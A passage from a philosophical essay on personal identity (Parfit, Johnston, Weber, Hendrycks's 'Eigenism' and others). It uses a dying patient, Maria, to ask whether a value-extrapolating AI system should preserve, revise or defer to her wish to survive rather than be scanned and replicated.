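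Yudkowsky does not decide how far an extrapolation should rewind people's moral views. It might keep their explicit theories unless that takes an enormous stretch, discount theories that rest on fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings that came before any theory. He worries that many explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil. But he also notes that the belief that God created souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery, so a procedure that removed everything built on false beliefs might remove some of what people now value most. Maria's conviction that nobody could take her place may also have grown out of false beliefs.

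### "Because it will be me"

Johnston thinks self-concern never depended on the soul, so he does not try to defend it against the soul's loss. He calls his position minimalism. On this view, people who reflect on a practice tend to form a metaphysical picture of what underlies it, but the picture is a by-product, and the practice was reasonable without it. *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* (Bělohrad, 2014) gives a full account of Johnston's argument.

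Johnston reads Parfit as holding that a body constitutes a person without being identical to her, somewhat as clay constitutes a statue. Maria's existence is then a different fact from her body's existence, although it adds nothing to the list of basic things in the world. Johnston calls this an ordinary further fact, though he is not defending the further-fact view. The existence of a soul would be a superlative further fact, because it would add something to the list. Johnston agrees that there are no superlative facts about persons, but he objects that Parfit revises our concerns as if such facts had justified them.

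On Johnston's account, these concerns are justified by their place in a family of similar ones. People care about their friends, relatives and neighbourhoods for their own sake, and someone who cared about none of them would lack something important in a human life. Nobody needs a theory of what friends are made of before caring about one. Each attachment is reasonable unless someone gives a reason to doubt it, and people can't doubt all of them at once. So if someone asks Maria why she cares about the patient who will be in her bed next week, she can answer that the patient will be her.

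Johnston illustrates this with a case in which a machine makes a perfect replica of you but leaves you slightly forgetful and disoriented. One of you has to go on a space mission and never come back. The replica now has more of your earlier psychology than you do, so if psychological continuity and connectedness were what mattered, you should want the replica to stay and be willing to go yourself. But almost anyone would rather send the replica. If the machine had instead copied a friend, and you preferred to keep the replica because its memory was better, Johnston thinks your friend could fairly complain that you only ever cared about a set of psychological traits.

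These cases show how strongly people feel, which Parfit does not dispute. In *The unimportance of identity*, he says he would not look forward to the life of a Replica who was going to take up his life where he left off. But he thinks this kind of concern may weaken, and that people may see it is groundless, once they accept reductionism. So the astronaut example won't persuade anyone who already suspects that the feeling rests on an illusion.

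Parfit's argument for that suspicion is that personal identity just consists in certain other facts, and if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter, so identity can't matter. Johnston calls this an argument from below, since it goes from small facts to large ones. He replies with an argument from above, that if it matters that Maria survives, then whatever her survival consists in matters too, because it makes up her survival. Kowalczyk (2022) gives a parallel in *Johnston versus Johnston*. Suppose pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, and that other fibres are very similar but slightly thicker because they have an insulating sheath. A sheath on a nerve doesn't seem to matter when considered alone, but we would decide that it did if it made the difference between pain and no pain.

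Johnston also argues that Parfit's reasoning proves too much. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself, so by Parfit's reasoning nothing would matter. This is close to the complaint about warmth. Parfit answers that he meant a tighter relation than the one between people and particles. Someone who knew all the physical and psychological continuities, and understood the word "person", could work out the facts about persons. Knowing the movements of particles and understanding English would not be enough. He thinks that in his kind of case, the question whether a later person is Maria only concerns how to describe what everyone already knows will happen, and that it is irrational to care about that question.

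Parfit supports this with the example of a patient who will never be conscious again but whose heart is still beating. Someone arguing from below asks whether the heartbeat does the patient or anyone else any good and, if it doesn't, concludes that it doesn't matter that he is still alive. Someone arguing from above could say that it is good to be alive, that the heartbeat keeps him alive, and that doctors should therefore keep it going for years. Many people will side with Parfit about this patient, but they can still think that Maria's survival matters, because it would include nearly everything that makes a life worth having.

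The disagreement comes down to how closely facts about persons depend on the facts beneath them. In a review of *Reading Parfit*, the collection that includes Johnston's essay, Merricks (1999) reports that Johnston takes the relation to be supervenience, which means roughly that the facts about persons cannot differ unless the facts beneath them also differ. That relation is weak enough to leave a person's survival as important as it ever was. Merricks found that the contributors generally agreed with Johnston that reductionism does not have the practical consequences Parfit drew from it. Robert Adams, for instance, objected to the step from "less deep" to "less important". But the contributors argued for that conclusion in different ways, and Merricks thought this was because they disagreed about what reductionism is. He found that they agreed on only three claims about Parfit's view, which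 even together were too vague to count as a metaphysics of persons.

Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and reductionism*, answers the charge of irrationality more generally. He argues that many of the boundaries people live by follow their deepest practical concerns rather than divisions in nature. When those concerns survive criticism, he writes, the boundaries are as deep "as anything ever gets".

This gives Maria a reason to want to survive, whatever metaphysicians discover. Her death could also be bad even if the replica preserved much of what mattered in her life, as Hummel points out in *Survival by Redescription*. But "because it will be me" answers her question only if she knows whether the later woman will be her. Bělohrad raises this problem with the case of a person who faces dementia and is deciding whether to sign an advance directive. Telling her to care about the later patient because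 it will be her assumes what informed people dispute. Bělohrad accepts that self-concern is natural but thinks a theory of identity is still useful in doubtful cases.

According to Kowalczyk, Johnston argued that survival requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, the brain, so Maria's replica would be somebody else. He also argued that whether we survive teletransportation is, in some sense, up to us. He allowed that if a person's brain were split between two bodies, it would be reasonable to extend self-concern to both of the people who woke up, because the case is so strange that ordinary concern neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A reviser could ask why being replicated by a scanner isn't strange enough to make it reasonable to extend self-concern to the replica. Johnston would have to answer that Maria's case is clear, which depends on his theory of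 what survival is rather than on his defence of caring about it.

### What caring about persons is good for

In a 1986 article in *Ethics*, Susan Wolf defended the ordinary interest in persons on practical grounds. She argued that people have reason to care about whole persons, rather than psychologically connected stretches of a life, because lives and relationships go better that way. Parents, for example, can love a small child and the adult she will become as one person, although the two may share few memories or traits.

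In his reply in the same volume, *Comments*, Parfit (1986) holds that whether an attitude is rational depends on the connections it is about, not on the good effects of having it. That seems right. If someone paid you to be afraid of butterflies, you would have a reason to acquire the fear, but butterflies would be no more dangerous. But a system that extrapolates Maria's values has to work out what she would want, and she might well want to keep an attitude because of what it does for her life, even if she no longer thought it correct. Wolf's point therefore seems stronger as advice about extrapolation than as an answer to Parfit.

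Its weakness is that she was defending a general way of caring, suited to a world where nobody makes replicas. It could be good for people to care about whole persons all their lives and still be good for Maria to make an exception at the end of hers.

Christine Korsgaard's defence, which Bělohrad also discusses, starts from agency. A person has only one body to act with, so she has to settle her conflicting desires and do one thing. She also has plans that take time, and to carry them out she has to identify with whoever will have her body later, as she does even when brushing her teeth. Korsgaard concludes that a person has reason to be concerned about her own future even where her psychological connections to her future self are weak.

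Bělohrad doubts that people's plans reach far enough to unify a whole life. He cites a study in which adults aged 26 to 30 valued $1,000 in a year's time at only $442 today, and 14- and 15-year-olds valued it at $343. This is a problem for Korsgaard's claim about old age, but less so for Maria's question, which is about the next few weeks. Korsgaard's view applies less clearly to the replica, which would take over Maria's plans but not the body that forced her to act as one agent. Korsgaard allows that families and companies can form larger agents around shared projects, so the replica's relation to Maria might be like that of a very loyal relative.

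### Survival as a fact of its own

So far the defenders of concern for survival have accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that survival consists only of ordinary physical and psychological facts. Richard Swinburne rejects this. He believes that people have immaterial souls. As Garrett (2004) notes in *Johnston on Fission*, Swinburne can therefore say that if surgeons divided a person's brain between two bodies, that person might survive as just one of the two resulting people.

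Parfit did not believe in souls, but he explains what difference a soul would make in a case like Maria's, where half the brain has been replaced. Her soul might stay with the brain, or another soul might replace it, and these would be different outcomes. On this view, Maria's wish to survive needs no special defense because it is about something real, and a system that revised it would be making a factual mistake with terrible consequences.

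A system that took souls seriously would still have to guess where they go. Medical care would keep Maria in the conditions in which people with souls, if there are any, have always lived. Nobody knows what a scanner would do to a soul, and the woman who woke up after the scan could not tell anyone whether she had Maria's. This favours medical care, though it is hard to say how strongly. What Maria means by dying also matters. If she expects her soul to outlast her body, she doesn't think the disease will end her existence, and her wish not to die may be mainly a wish to stay with her children.

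On the biological view, survival can be a distinct fact without a soul. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, treats "What are we?" as a question that calls for evidence about the natural world, and says that nobody could find out by reflection alone whether we are brains or organisms. A familiar argument that we are organisms starts with the human animal that is certainly in Maria's bed. It has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Maria were something other than this animal, there would be two thinkers in the bed. Parfit tried to avoid this by claiming that a person is only the part of the animal that, strictly speaking, does the thinking. Olson (2015) disputes that claim.

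If Maria is the organism, it is harder to argue from below. That argument requires her survival to consist in some other fact that doesn't matter, but here "Maria lives" and "this organism lives" are the same fact. In *Experiences, subjects, and conceptual schemes*, Parfit calls the view that each of us is a human body "hyper-reductionist", because it does not even distinguish persons from their bodies. He answers that if surgeons replaced half a body at once, whether the result was the same body, and so the same person, could be merely a matter of words. But Maria's scan is not a borderline case of that kind, since it destroys the organism completely.

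The usual objection to the biological view involves transplants. Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed, that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease, and that surgeons can graft his head onto his twin's body. If people are bodies, and a body goes where most of it goes, then the man who wakes up is the twin, who wrongly thinks he is Derek. Most people find this hard to believe. Madden discusses the reply that psychology may be relevant to whether an organism persists, and Merricks mentions that John McDowell also suggested a link between the two. Parfit points out that someone who thinks we are animals could say that a human animal survives as long as its most important part, the brain, goes on working. The animal would then go with the head. Maria would not survive the scan on either version of the biological view.

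The biological view is a theory of what we are, not a defence of caring about our survival, and Olson allows that our concern for the future may follow psychology instead. Johnston's argument could supply that defence, since he defends caring about one's own future without settling what one is. Together, the two positions make a stronger case against scanning Maria than either makes alone, but only for someone who accepts both.

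### Which survival to preserve

A system that preserves Maria's concern for survival still has the practical problem of identifying what to keep going, because some of the things that normally make up her survival can continue without the others.

| What happens to Maria | Same organism | Same brain | Psychological continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain damage leaves her permanently unconscious | Yes | Damaged | No |
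| Surgeons move her brain into another body | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| The system scans her and builds a replica | No | No | Yes, with an unusual cause |

Yudkowsky recognized that a rescue could face this problem. Suppose the warmth-loving species had used one word for the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace, valued both, and then learned that they have nothing physical in common. It might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warmth, or the discovery might change how it felt about one of them. He calls this a complex rescue and gives no rule for it, because it is no longer obvious which of the underlying things the species should value.

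The choice between care and a scan for Maria depends on how the system divides the value of her survival. In the earlier figures, her survival is worth 100 and care has a one-in-five chance of saving her, so care is worth 20. If the system divides the 100 equally between the organism, the brain and her psychology, the replica is worth about 33 and the system chooses the scan. If it reserves the 100 for all three together and gives a replica only the 10 that Maria gave it, it chooses care. The choice changes when psychology alone is worth 20. Maria's life so far doesn't reveal the right shares, because the three have always occurred together. De Blanc's map couldn't reveal them either, because it uses only what states predict.

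The best reply is that the system doesn't have to divide the value among the candidates for what survival consists in, as long as it can protect them all at once. Every day of Maria's life, her survival has consisted in the continuation of a living organism with a working brain and a continuous psychology. Under Yudkowsky's default rule, that whole combination inherits the value, and anyone who wants to assign a share of it to one part alone needs a further argument. So the system should cure the disease in the body she has, keep her brain working, and avoid drugs that would change her character. If she has a soul, ordinary treatment presumably leaves it in place. A surgeon who repairs a heart valve does all this without taking a side on what persons are, and a reductionist patient has as much reason to want the repair as one who believes in souls.

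That covers most of medicine, but it doesn't fit Maria's case very well. If the system declines the scan to protect everything together, there is a four in five chance that the organism, the working brain and anyone who remembers her life from the inside will all be lost.

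## The case for revising it into concern for continuity

Someone who would revise Maria's wish thinks the system should not run that four-in-five risk. If treatment fails, her memories, plans and attachments will be lost with her, whereas the scan would certainly preserve them. Most of the arguments for this view come from Parfit. Several of them are needed to justify using the scanner, so a person can accept the early ones and still decide against it.

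### Turning into Greta Garbo

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a surgeon who will hurt you and, while you are in pain, replace your memories with Napoleon's. Most people would still dread the pain. In Parfit's retelling, the pain might fill your mind so completely that you wouldn't notice the switch. This seems to show that you survive as long as your brain does, whatever happens to your psychology.

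Parfit replies with a range of cases instead of a single one. In his Psychological Spectrum, the surgeon flips more and more switches, each of which replaces a few memories with a few of Napoleon's. In his Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace more and more cells with exact duplicates. At the far end they destroy the whole body and build a replica, as the scanner would with Maria. You could say that you would survive every case in either range, and most people find that easier to believe than a hidden point at which one more cell kills you.

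The Combined Spectrum blocks this way out. The new cells are now copies of those that Greta Garbo had at thirty. After the first few, the man who wakes up has Parfit's memories but enjoys acting. Near the far end, the woman who wakes up has a few of Parfit's habits and is otherwise just like Garbo. At the far end, nothing of Parfit is left. The argument runs:

1. Memory and character depend on the brain, so replacing more of its cells changes a person by degrees.
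2. If the surgeons do nothing, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If they replace everything, it is not.
3. Neighbouring cases differ by a few cells and one small change of character, and so small a difference cannot be the whole difference between his living and dying.
4. So in some cases in the middle, the question whether he is still alive has no answer, although someone who knew which cells and traits had changed would know everything.

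Believers in souls can deny the first premise. If a soul carried a person's memory and character, surgeons might find that replacing cells did nothing until some critical point, when the patient suddenly became somebody else. Parfit accepts that this could have been true, but thinks the evidence about brains is against it. A believer could also say that the soul leaves without any visible sign, which means denying the third premise and accepting a sharp line that nobody could find.

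Some people who don't believe in souls also think that the question of whether someone survives must always have a definite answer. Parfit asks them what would differ between the cases on either side of a line between survival and death. They could draw the line by decree, but he thinks it would be irrational to treat one case as survival and its neighbour as death because of an arbitrary line.

The Combined Spectrum gives Maria less reason to accept the scan than it may seem to, because the scan is at the far end of the Physical Spectrum rather than among the vague cases in the middle. An animalist can accept any amount of vagueness in those cases and still insist that the organism in the bed dies at the far end. The argument gives Maria a reason to reconsider if she refuses the scan because she thinks there must always be a deep yes-or-no fact about whether she will wake up, but not if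 she refuses because she wants this body to live.

### Two survivors

In his argument from fission, Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each of his two brothers' bodies. Two men wake up, and both have his memories and character.

1. If the surgeons had destroyed one half and successfully transplanted the other, he would have survived. People do survive the loss of half a brain, and it seems clear to him that he would go where his whole brain went.
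2. When both transplants succeed, his relation to each man is, in itself, the same as his relation to a single survivor would have been.
3. He cannot be both men, and nothing favours one over the other, so the best description is that he is neither.
4. How much a relation to a future person matters depends mainly on the relation itself, and hardly at all on whether he has it to someone else too.
5. So he has nearly everything that matters in survival, although nobody who wakes up is him.

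He writes this as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is psychological continuity or connectedness (or both) with the right kind of cause, and U is the fact that R holds with only one future person. If R matters and adding U can make only a small difference to its value, then identity matters mostly because it includes R.

Parfit allows that division differs slightly from ordinary survival. Each of the two resulting men would have to live alongside someone uncannily like himself, and both would love the same woman and want to write the same book. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, if the original man had always wanted to be both. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to a patient who refuses a drug that would double his years of life because he believes it is fatal.

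Animalists deny the first premise because they think the organism stays on the operating table when half its brain is removed. Swinburne denies the third, because a soul could go with one half. David Lewis, another leading reductionist, also denied it. He held that two people share one body until the operation and that each survives it. Johnston accepts that concern can extend to both men but treats the case as an exception that shows nothing about ordinary concern.

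The fourth premise seems the hardest to give up. Without it, a man's prospects could be excellent or terrible depending on whether an operation in the next room succeeds, even though his own operation is unchanged. So the argument gives good reason to think that someone can have what matters in survival without identity. But unlike the survivors of fission, who each have half of a living brain, Maria's replica would have none of hers.

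### From the brain to a record of it

Parfit lists four things that a reductionist could care about: physical continuity, R with its normal cause, R with any reliable cause, and R with any cause at all. He argues for the last of these roughly as follows:

1. Nobody minds having a transplanted organ that works as well as the old one, so if any part of the body matters, it is the brain.
2. The brain matters because it carries psychological continuity.
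3. If that is why it matters, then it would not matter if an exact duplicate replaced it and carried the same continuity.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which requires "because" to mean "only because". He supports this step with an analogy. If artificial eyes gave blind people sensations just like those of normal sight, it would be odd to reject them for having an abnormal cause. But eyes are instruments for seeing, and the two sides disagree about whether Maria's brain is an instrument for having her mind or part of what she is.

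People often want to keep their original wedding ring and would not accept an exact copy. He concedes that a mild preference of this kind for one's own brain and body may not be irrational, but he thinks a strong one would be.

Suppose this preference takes 10 points off the value of Maria's replica. The replica would then be worth 90 to her instead of 10, and the scan would be better than medical care, which is worth 20. The scan is better whenever the replica is worth more than 20, so someone who wants to revise her wish only has to persuade her that replication is more than a fifth as good as survival.

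The Branch Line, Parfit's story of the traveller who steps out of the scanner with a damaged heart and talks to his Replica on Mars, is a test of this conclusion. He argues that the traveller's prospect is still nearly as good as survival:

1. If the scanner had destroyed the traveller at once, his prospect would have been about as good as survival.
2. The new scanner adds only a few days on Earth that the Replica will not remember.
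3. Losing a short stretch of life in this way is not like dying. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the half-hour before he fell asleep, and he once found under his razor a letter he had written to himself during such a stretch.
4. It also doesn't matter much that the traveller is unaware of what the Replica is thinking. Parfit can imagine dividing his own mind for ten minutes in a physics exam, so that he works in two streams of thought and neither is aware of the other.
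5. So the traveller's relation to his Replica contains almost everything that matters.

The analogies are ingenious, but the man who took the pill woke up the next morning with the same brain. Opponents deny the first premise, largely because of the Branch Line. The Replica is related to the man who pressed the button that morning in the same way whether or not the scanner destroyed him. If a conversation with the Replica convinces the traveller that his own death is still coming and still terrible, he can infer that the original scanner was no better.

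Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He attributes the difficulty to the awkwardness of directing one's concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along another life. He also concedes that if the Replica had been living his own life for forty years, one's relation to him would be much less good than ordinary survival, though still better than ordinary death.

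In *Never forget where you came from*, a set of lecture notes, Moore and Gottlieb challenge the whole method. They ask why, if personal identity is a biological fact that holds up across the events of real lives, a theory of rational concern should have to cover science fiction as well as those events. They also raise the possibility that no machine could make an exact replica of an animal. Their reply is sensible for nearly every patient who has ever lived, but it doesn't help the system in charge of Maria, which has a scanner and has to decide whether to use it. If the scanner's replicas were somewhat inexact, Parfit could say that they kept somewhat less of what matters.

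### The moderate claim and the extreme claim

Even if all these arguments succeed, they show only that Maria's relation to her replica is about as good as ordinary survival, not how good ordinary survival is.

Whether reductionism supports revising concern for survival into concern for continuity depends on which of Parfit's claims one adds to it. The Moderate Claim is that relation R (psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause) gives reason for special concern about one's own future. The Extreme Claim is that only a further fact could give such a reason. Perry, himself a reductionist, came close to the Extreme Claim. He thought that, apart from any effect on my present projects, I have no more reason to prevent my own future pain than a stranger's.

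Swinburne had written that psychological and physical continuity surely has no value in itself. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), Parfit replied by comparing the further fact to the sun and the continuities to a daytime moon, which looks faint beside the sun but may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun sets. Similarly, someone who becomes a reductionist, and so stops believing in the further fact, may come to think that the continuities matter most. Parfit withdrew this answer two years later in *Reasons and Persons*, because someone who thought that only the further fact gave enough reason for concern about one's future would not change their mind after ceasing to believe in it.

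Parfit also considered an argument from love. People have special concern for their children, though no further fact of personal identity connects parent and child, so perhaps R can justify special concern too. But an extremist can again ask why anyone should care now about what their children will feel later. Concern for a child also differs in kind from concern for oneself. A father may be more upset about his daughter's coming operation than about his own, but he does not anticipate feeling her pain, and perhaps only a further fact could justify anticipation. He knew of no argument that refuted either claim.

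The revision is meant to let Maria accept the replica because it keeps what she really cared about. The Extreme Claim threatens this justification. If she never had a reason to care about her own future, the reasoning that removes her objection to the scan also removes her reason to want it.

In the running example, Maria values her own survival at 100 and a replica at 10, because the replica could look after her children. Suppose that 10 of the 100 is also for the children's sake, and the other 90 is special concern for herself.

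| View | Worth of survival | Worth of the replica | Value of care | Value of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Moderate: the 90 attaches to continuity | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Extreme: nothing justifies the 90 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The system chooses the scan on both reductionist views, but on the extreme view it does so only because someone has to look after the children. If a foster family could do that equally well, the system would no longer have this reason to prefer the scan to letting her die. Anyone who thinks that would be a mistake needs to accept the Moderate Claim as well as reductionism.

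Later writers have not removed the difficulty. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) defends the view that there is no relevant difference between teletransportation and ordinary survival, but concedes that the argument may leave us with little prudential reason to care about survival at all. One could instead appeal to what Maria would in fact want. Parfit reports that becoming a reductionist made him care less about his own future, but still much more than about a stranger's. It is an empirical question how common that reaction is, and an extremist would say that a concern can persist without being justified.

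The Moderate Claim also applies to ordinary lives. Connectedness, unlike continuity, comes in degrees, and Parfit argues that it is not irrational to care less about an important relation when it holds to a lesser degree. A woman of forty has fewer direct psychological links to herself at ninety than to herself next year, so she may rationally care less about being ninety. Parfit answers the objection that all of her future is equally hers with an analogy. Given evolution, the birds outside his window are as truly his relatives as his children are, yet he may still leave his children more money.

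This discount does not affect the choice between the replica and a cured Maria, because both would grow less like the present Maria at about the same rate. It could affect an ordinary decision, such as whether she should endure a painful year now to gain five more years in her nineties. A system that advises patients on whether to have operations such as heart valve repairs might have to take a side on what persons are, even though the surgeon who performs them does not.

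### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns Parfit's idea that what matters comes in degrees into a formula. He wants to know what an AI has reason to care about when engineers can copy, pause or merge it, and he then applies the same theory to human beings. An agent with pattern $u$ evaluates an outcome by

$$S_u=\sum_i c_u(i)\cdot w(i)$$

Here $w(i)$ is the wellbeing of individual $i$, and $c_u(i)$ is connectedness, the degree to which $i$ carries the agent's pattern. An egoist sets $c_u$ to 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same value. Hendrycks wants a position in between, where a person's spouse and friends count more than strangers but less than the person herself.

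He measures connectedness by shared information, with a discount for redundancy. If the pattern is a set of independent pieces, or tiles, then

$$c_u(i)=\sum_{X}\frac{H(X)}{n(X)\,H(u)}$$

The sum runs over the tiles of the pattern that $i$ carries. $H(u)$ is the amount of information in the whole pattern, $H(X)$ is the amount in tile $X$, and $n(X)$ is the number of individuals who carry that tile. So everyone who carries a tile shares the credit for it equally. The rule comes from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing credit among people who contribute to a joint result.

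Suppose that Maria's pattern contains 100 bits. (A real person's would contain vastly more.) Sixty are private memories, and forty are things like knowing English, which so many people share that her part of the credit is close to zero. Her connectedness to her own pattern is then about 60/100, or 0.6. Now a scanner that does no harm makes a perfect copy of her. Two women carry each private memory, so each gets half the credit, or 0.3. If one of them dies painlessly, the other goes back to 0.6. With wellbeing at 10 for anyone alive:

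| | Maria's $c$ | The copy's $c$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 0.6 | – | 6 |
| After copying | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| After Maria's death | – | 0.6 | 6 |

Maria has just watched her copy walk out of the hospital, and she says that she is about to lose everything. Under the formula, her loss is zero because the total never changes.

Hendrycks's illustration is a warehouse with the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 of them does not harm the play, and he thinks shutting down identical copies of an AI is more like closing browser tabs than killing people. That is plausible for a play, because a copy of *Hamlet* has no point of view. But Maria is complaining about what will happen to one carrier of the pattern, and the formula gives no weight to which carrier it is.

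The result also depends on Maria and her copy having equal wellbeing. If Maria is ill and has a wellbeing of 2, while her healthy copy has 8, the total with both alive is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3. If Maria dies, the copy takes over her share of the credit and the total rises to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Under the formula, her death is therefore an improvement, even though her life was worth living. New private memories would make her a little less redundant each day, and Hendrycks thinks the norms that let people cooperate give further reasons not to harm them. But these reasons have to outweigh a gain that comes only from how the formula divides credit.

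The essay *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects to the same feature. It argues that, under this theory, if an enormous number of copies of a person are already suffering, creating many more suffering copies hardly makes things worse, because they only split the existing concern more ways. And if the universe is infinite and contains endless duplicates of everyone on Earth, the interests of everyone on Earth shrink to nothing. Parfit, by contrast, thought one reason to welcome division was that two lives contain twice as many years.

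Hendrycks does not regard the discount as essential and says that there may be better ways to measure connectedness. Without it, Maria and her copy would each count fully, so copying her would double the total and her death would halve it again. That is closer to what she says about her own death, but it would also seem to favor copying oneself as often as possible. The scanner in Maria's hospital destroys her as it records her, so one woman carries the whole pattern both before and after the scan, and dropping the discount would not change how the scan is valued. At equal wellbeing, the scan is worth five times as much as care with a one-in-five chance of success, the same ratio as when the system's model leaves scans out.

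The appendices to *Eigenism* measure how bad a person's death is by the difference between total future connected wellbeing if she lives and if she dies. Hendrycks notes that the harm is much larger when someone leaves no descendants to carry the pattern. In his rough estimates for a typical person, the self has a connectedness of 0.577, a spouse 0.093 and an only child 0.085. These figures rest partly on informed guesses about how long people spend together and how fast memories fade. The tile formula has another odd effect when someone dies. If only Maria and her husband remember a holiday, his credit for it doubles when she dies, so his happiness then counts for more in the total that is supposed to represent her interests.

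Another appendix compares losing a spouse with losing an AI assistant that has a full backup. Anyone can restore the assistant, but the history shared with the spouse exists nowhere else. Hendrycks suggests an optional refinement that gives extra protection to whoever is hard to replace. People as they are now would get a great deal of this protection, but because nobody has a record of them. A harmless scan of Maria would therefore make her somewhat easier to replace and reduce her extra protection.

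Hendrycks says he is not proposing to replace embodied human lives with simulations. A living person carries her own pattern more densely than anything else does, and he would keep reconstruction as a backup for when ordinary continuity fails. It isn't clear whether a one-in-five chance of recovery counts as such a failure.

A pattern, in his sense, is a *practical* identity, made up of the roles, relationships and traits that shape what someone cares about. He presents his theory as compatible with a range of views about numerical identity, so Maria could accept every number in it and still believe that she will die in the scanner. The formula doesn't address whether that matters, and she would have to go back to Parfit's arguments about fission and the brain to decide.

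He leaves open whether the pattern should include all information about a person or only her psychology. If Maria thinks she is this organism, including the body would not give her what she wants. The scanner records the exact state of every cell, so the replica would match her body as well as her mind. But a measure of shared information can only show that the two bodies are alike, not that one grew out of the other.

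### Rival accounts of which continuity matters

Some philosophers accept that identity may not be what matters but think Parfit chose the wrong kind of continuity. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that no plausible version of the psychological account is purely psychological.

Gustafsson first argues that the links in psychological continuity must run in order from earlier to later. Suppose a person splits into two survivors, Lefty and Righty. Lefty has psychological links back to the original person, who has links forward to Righty. If a chain could run backwards and then forwards, Lefty would be psychologically continuous with Righty and ought to have special concern for him, as if Righty's future were his own, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson then argues that an account with this restriction is plausible only if the continuity also runs through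 a brain that continues to exist in space and time. On this view, a system could move Maria's brain to a healthy body but should not scan her.

Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, thinks that what matters is phenomenal continuity, the continuity of conscious experience. When someone hears a long note on a flute, each moment of the experience runs into the next, and overlapping experiences like these make up a stream of consciousness. Sleep interrupts the stream, but Weber follows the philosophers Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne in holding that yesterday's stream and today's belong together because the same brain could have produced one unbroken stream if it had stayed awake.

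He supports this with three cases. In the first, Martians make an atom-for-atom Duplicate of you on Mars while you go on living on Earth. If you learn that they will torture the Duplicate, you don't dread the pain as your own. In the second, an injection turns you into a Zombie that behaves just as you do, and in that sense has your whole psychology, but feels nothing, so you have no reason to look forward to the ice cream it will eat. In the third, a brain zap turns you into an Amnesiac with none of your memories or character, but you stay conscious throughout, and you would dread the Amnesiac's torture. Special concern seems to follow the stream of consciousness in all three cases, since it is absent in the first two, where only your psychology continues, and present in the third, where only the stream does.

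The Amnesiac is close to Williams's surgical patient, and Weber has a good explanation of why people still dread that patient's pain. Parfit had anticipated a similar explanation, so he added a moment of unconsciousness to the story to ensure that no chain of short-term memories would connect the patient before and after. Weber's bridge covers that moment, because the same brain could have carried the stream across it. Since this kind of continuity is a natural phenomenon that probably depends on physical facts, Weber can defend the dread without believing in souls.

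The Duplicate is less convincing as evidence about Maria. In Weber's case you are still alive on Earth, so you would naturally rather the Martians tortured somebody else, but after Maria's scan there is no second candidate for being her. Weber also has to assume that a stream of consciousness cannot pass from a brain to a copy of it, because phenomenal continuity needs the same underlying neural structure. That may well be right, but if it is wrong, his own account would support having the scan. He assumes the Moderate Claim as well, though he notes that Douglas Ehring has defended the Extreme Claim at length.

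*What Matters in Survival* (Savage 2023) argues that survival requires a self-directed life. Savage starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people wonderful but illusory experiences. Many people are horrified by the idea of entering it, even though a person could do so with her whole psychology intact. Savage's explanation is that the person inside cannot form true beliefs about her surroundings or act on them, so she no longer directs her life.

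She then describes a patient with a fatal brain disease who has two options. Doctors can store his entire psychology, about 2,500 terabytes, on a device so cold and bulky that he could only communicate by projecting thoughts onto a screen. Or they can compress it, losing some memories and desires, and put it in a body cloned from his. If the second option seems better, complete psychological continuity is not what he most needs.

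One could share these reactions and still think that being trapped in the machine or in the cold store is a bad way to survive rather than a failure to survive. The distinction may not matter much for the system's purposes, since Maria could reasonably want to avoid both. Savage's account would let the system use the scanner, even a slightly inaccurate one, as long as the woman who woke up could carry on with Maria's life.

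Suppose the hospital also has a drug that raises Maria's chance of recovery from one in five to one in two, but erases her memories and character while leaving her conscious throughout.

| Account | What the system tries to keep | Does the scan keep it? | Does the drug keep it, if it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Psychological continuity or connectedness, from any cause | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks | Someone who is doing well and carries her distinctive information | Yes | Very little of it |
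| Gustafsson | At least the same brain, if psychology is to count | No | The brain, but not the psychology |
| Weber | A stream of consciousness that her brain can continue | No, if a stream can't pass to a copy | Yes |
| Savage | A life that she directs towards her own ends | Yes | Probably not |

If the system follows Weber and counts only the 90 points of Maria's special concern for herself, excluding her concern for her children, the drug is worth 45, ordinary care is worth 18, and the scan is worth nothing. If it follows Parfit, the scan is worth about 90 and the drug is worth nothing, because the drug would only produce a stranger who looks like her. So two systems that both revise her wish into concern for continuity could each give her the treatment that the other rates as worthless.

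## The case for deferring to people who reject reductionism

A system that defers to Maria lets her choose between the scan, the drug and ordinary care, so it does not have to decide between Weber's view and Parfit's.

People could defend deferring to Maria for different reasons. Some would say that she has the right to run her own life even if she is wrong about persons. Others could appeal to rules that Yudkowsky first wrote for CEV, which make it easier to block a plan than to carry one out. A few philosophers hold that what a person survives depends partly on her own attitudes, so Maria and the man in the next room, who wants to use the scanner, may both be right about it.

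### Hearing the argument and still disagreeing

Yudkowsky lists several things a friend could do for Fred besides handing him the right box: advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into box A. For Maria, the equivalent of moving the diamond would be curing her, which would suit her best but is unlikely to succeed. The system can't show her the answer the way the friend could by opening the boxes, so it can only argue with her, and it may not persuade her.

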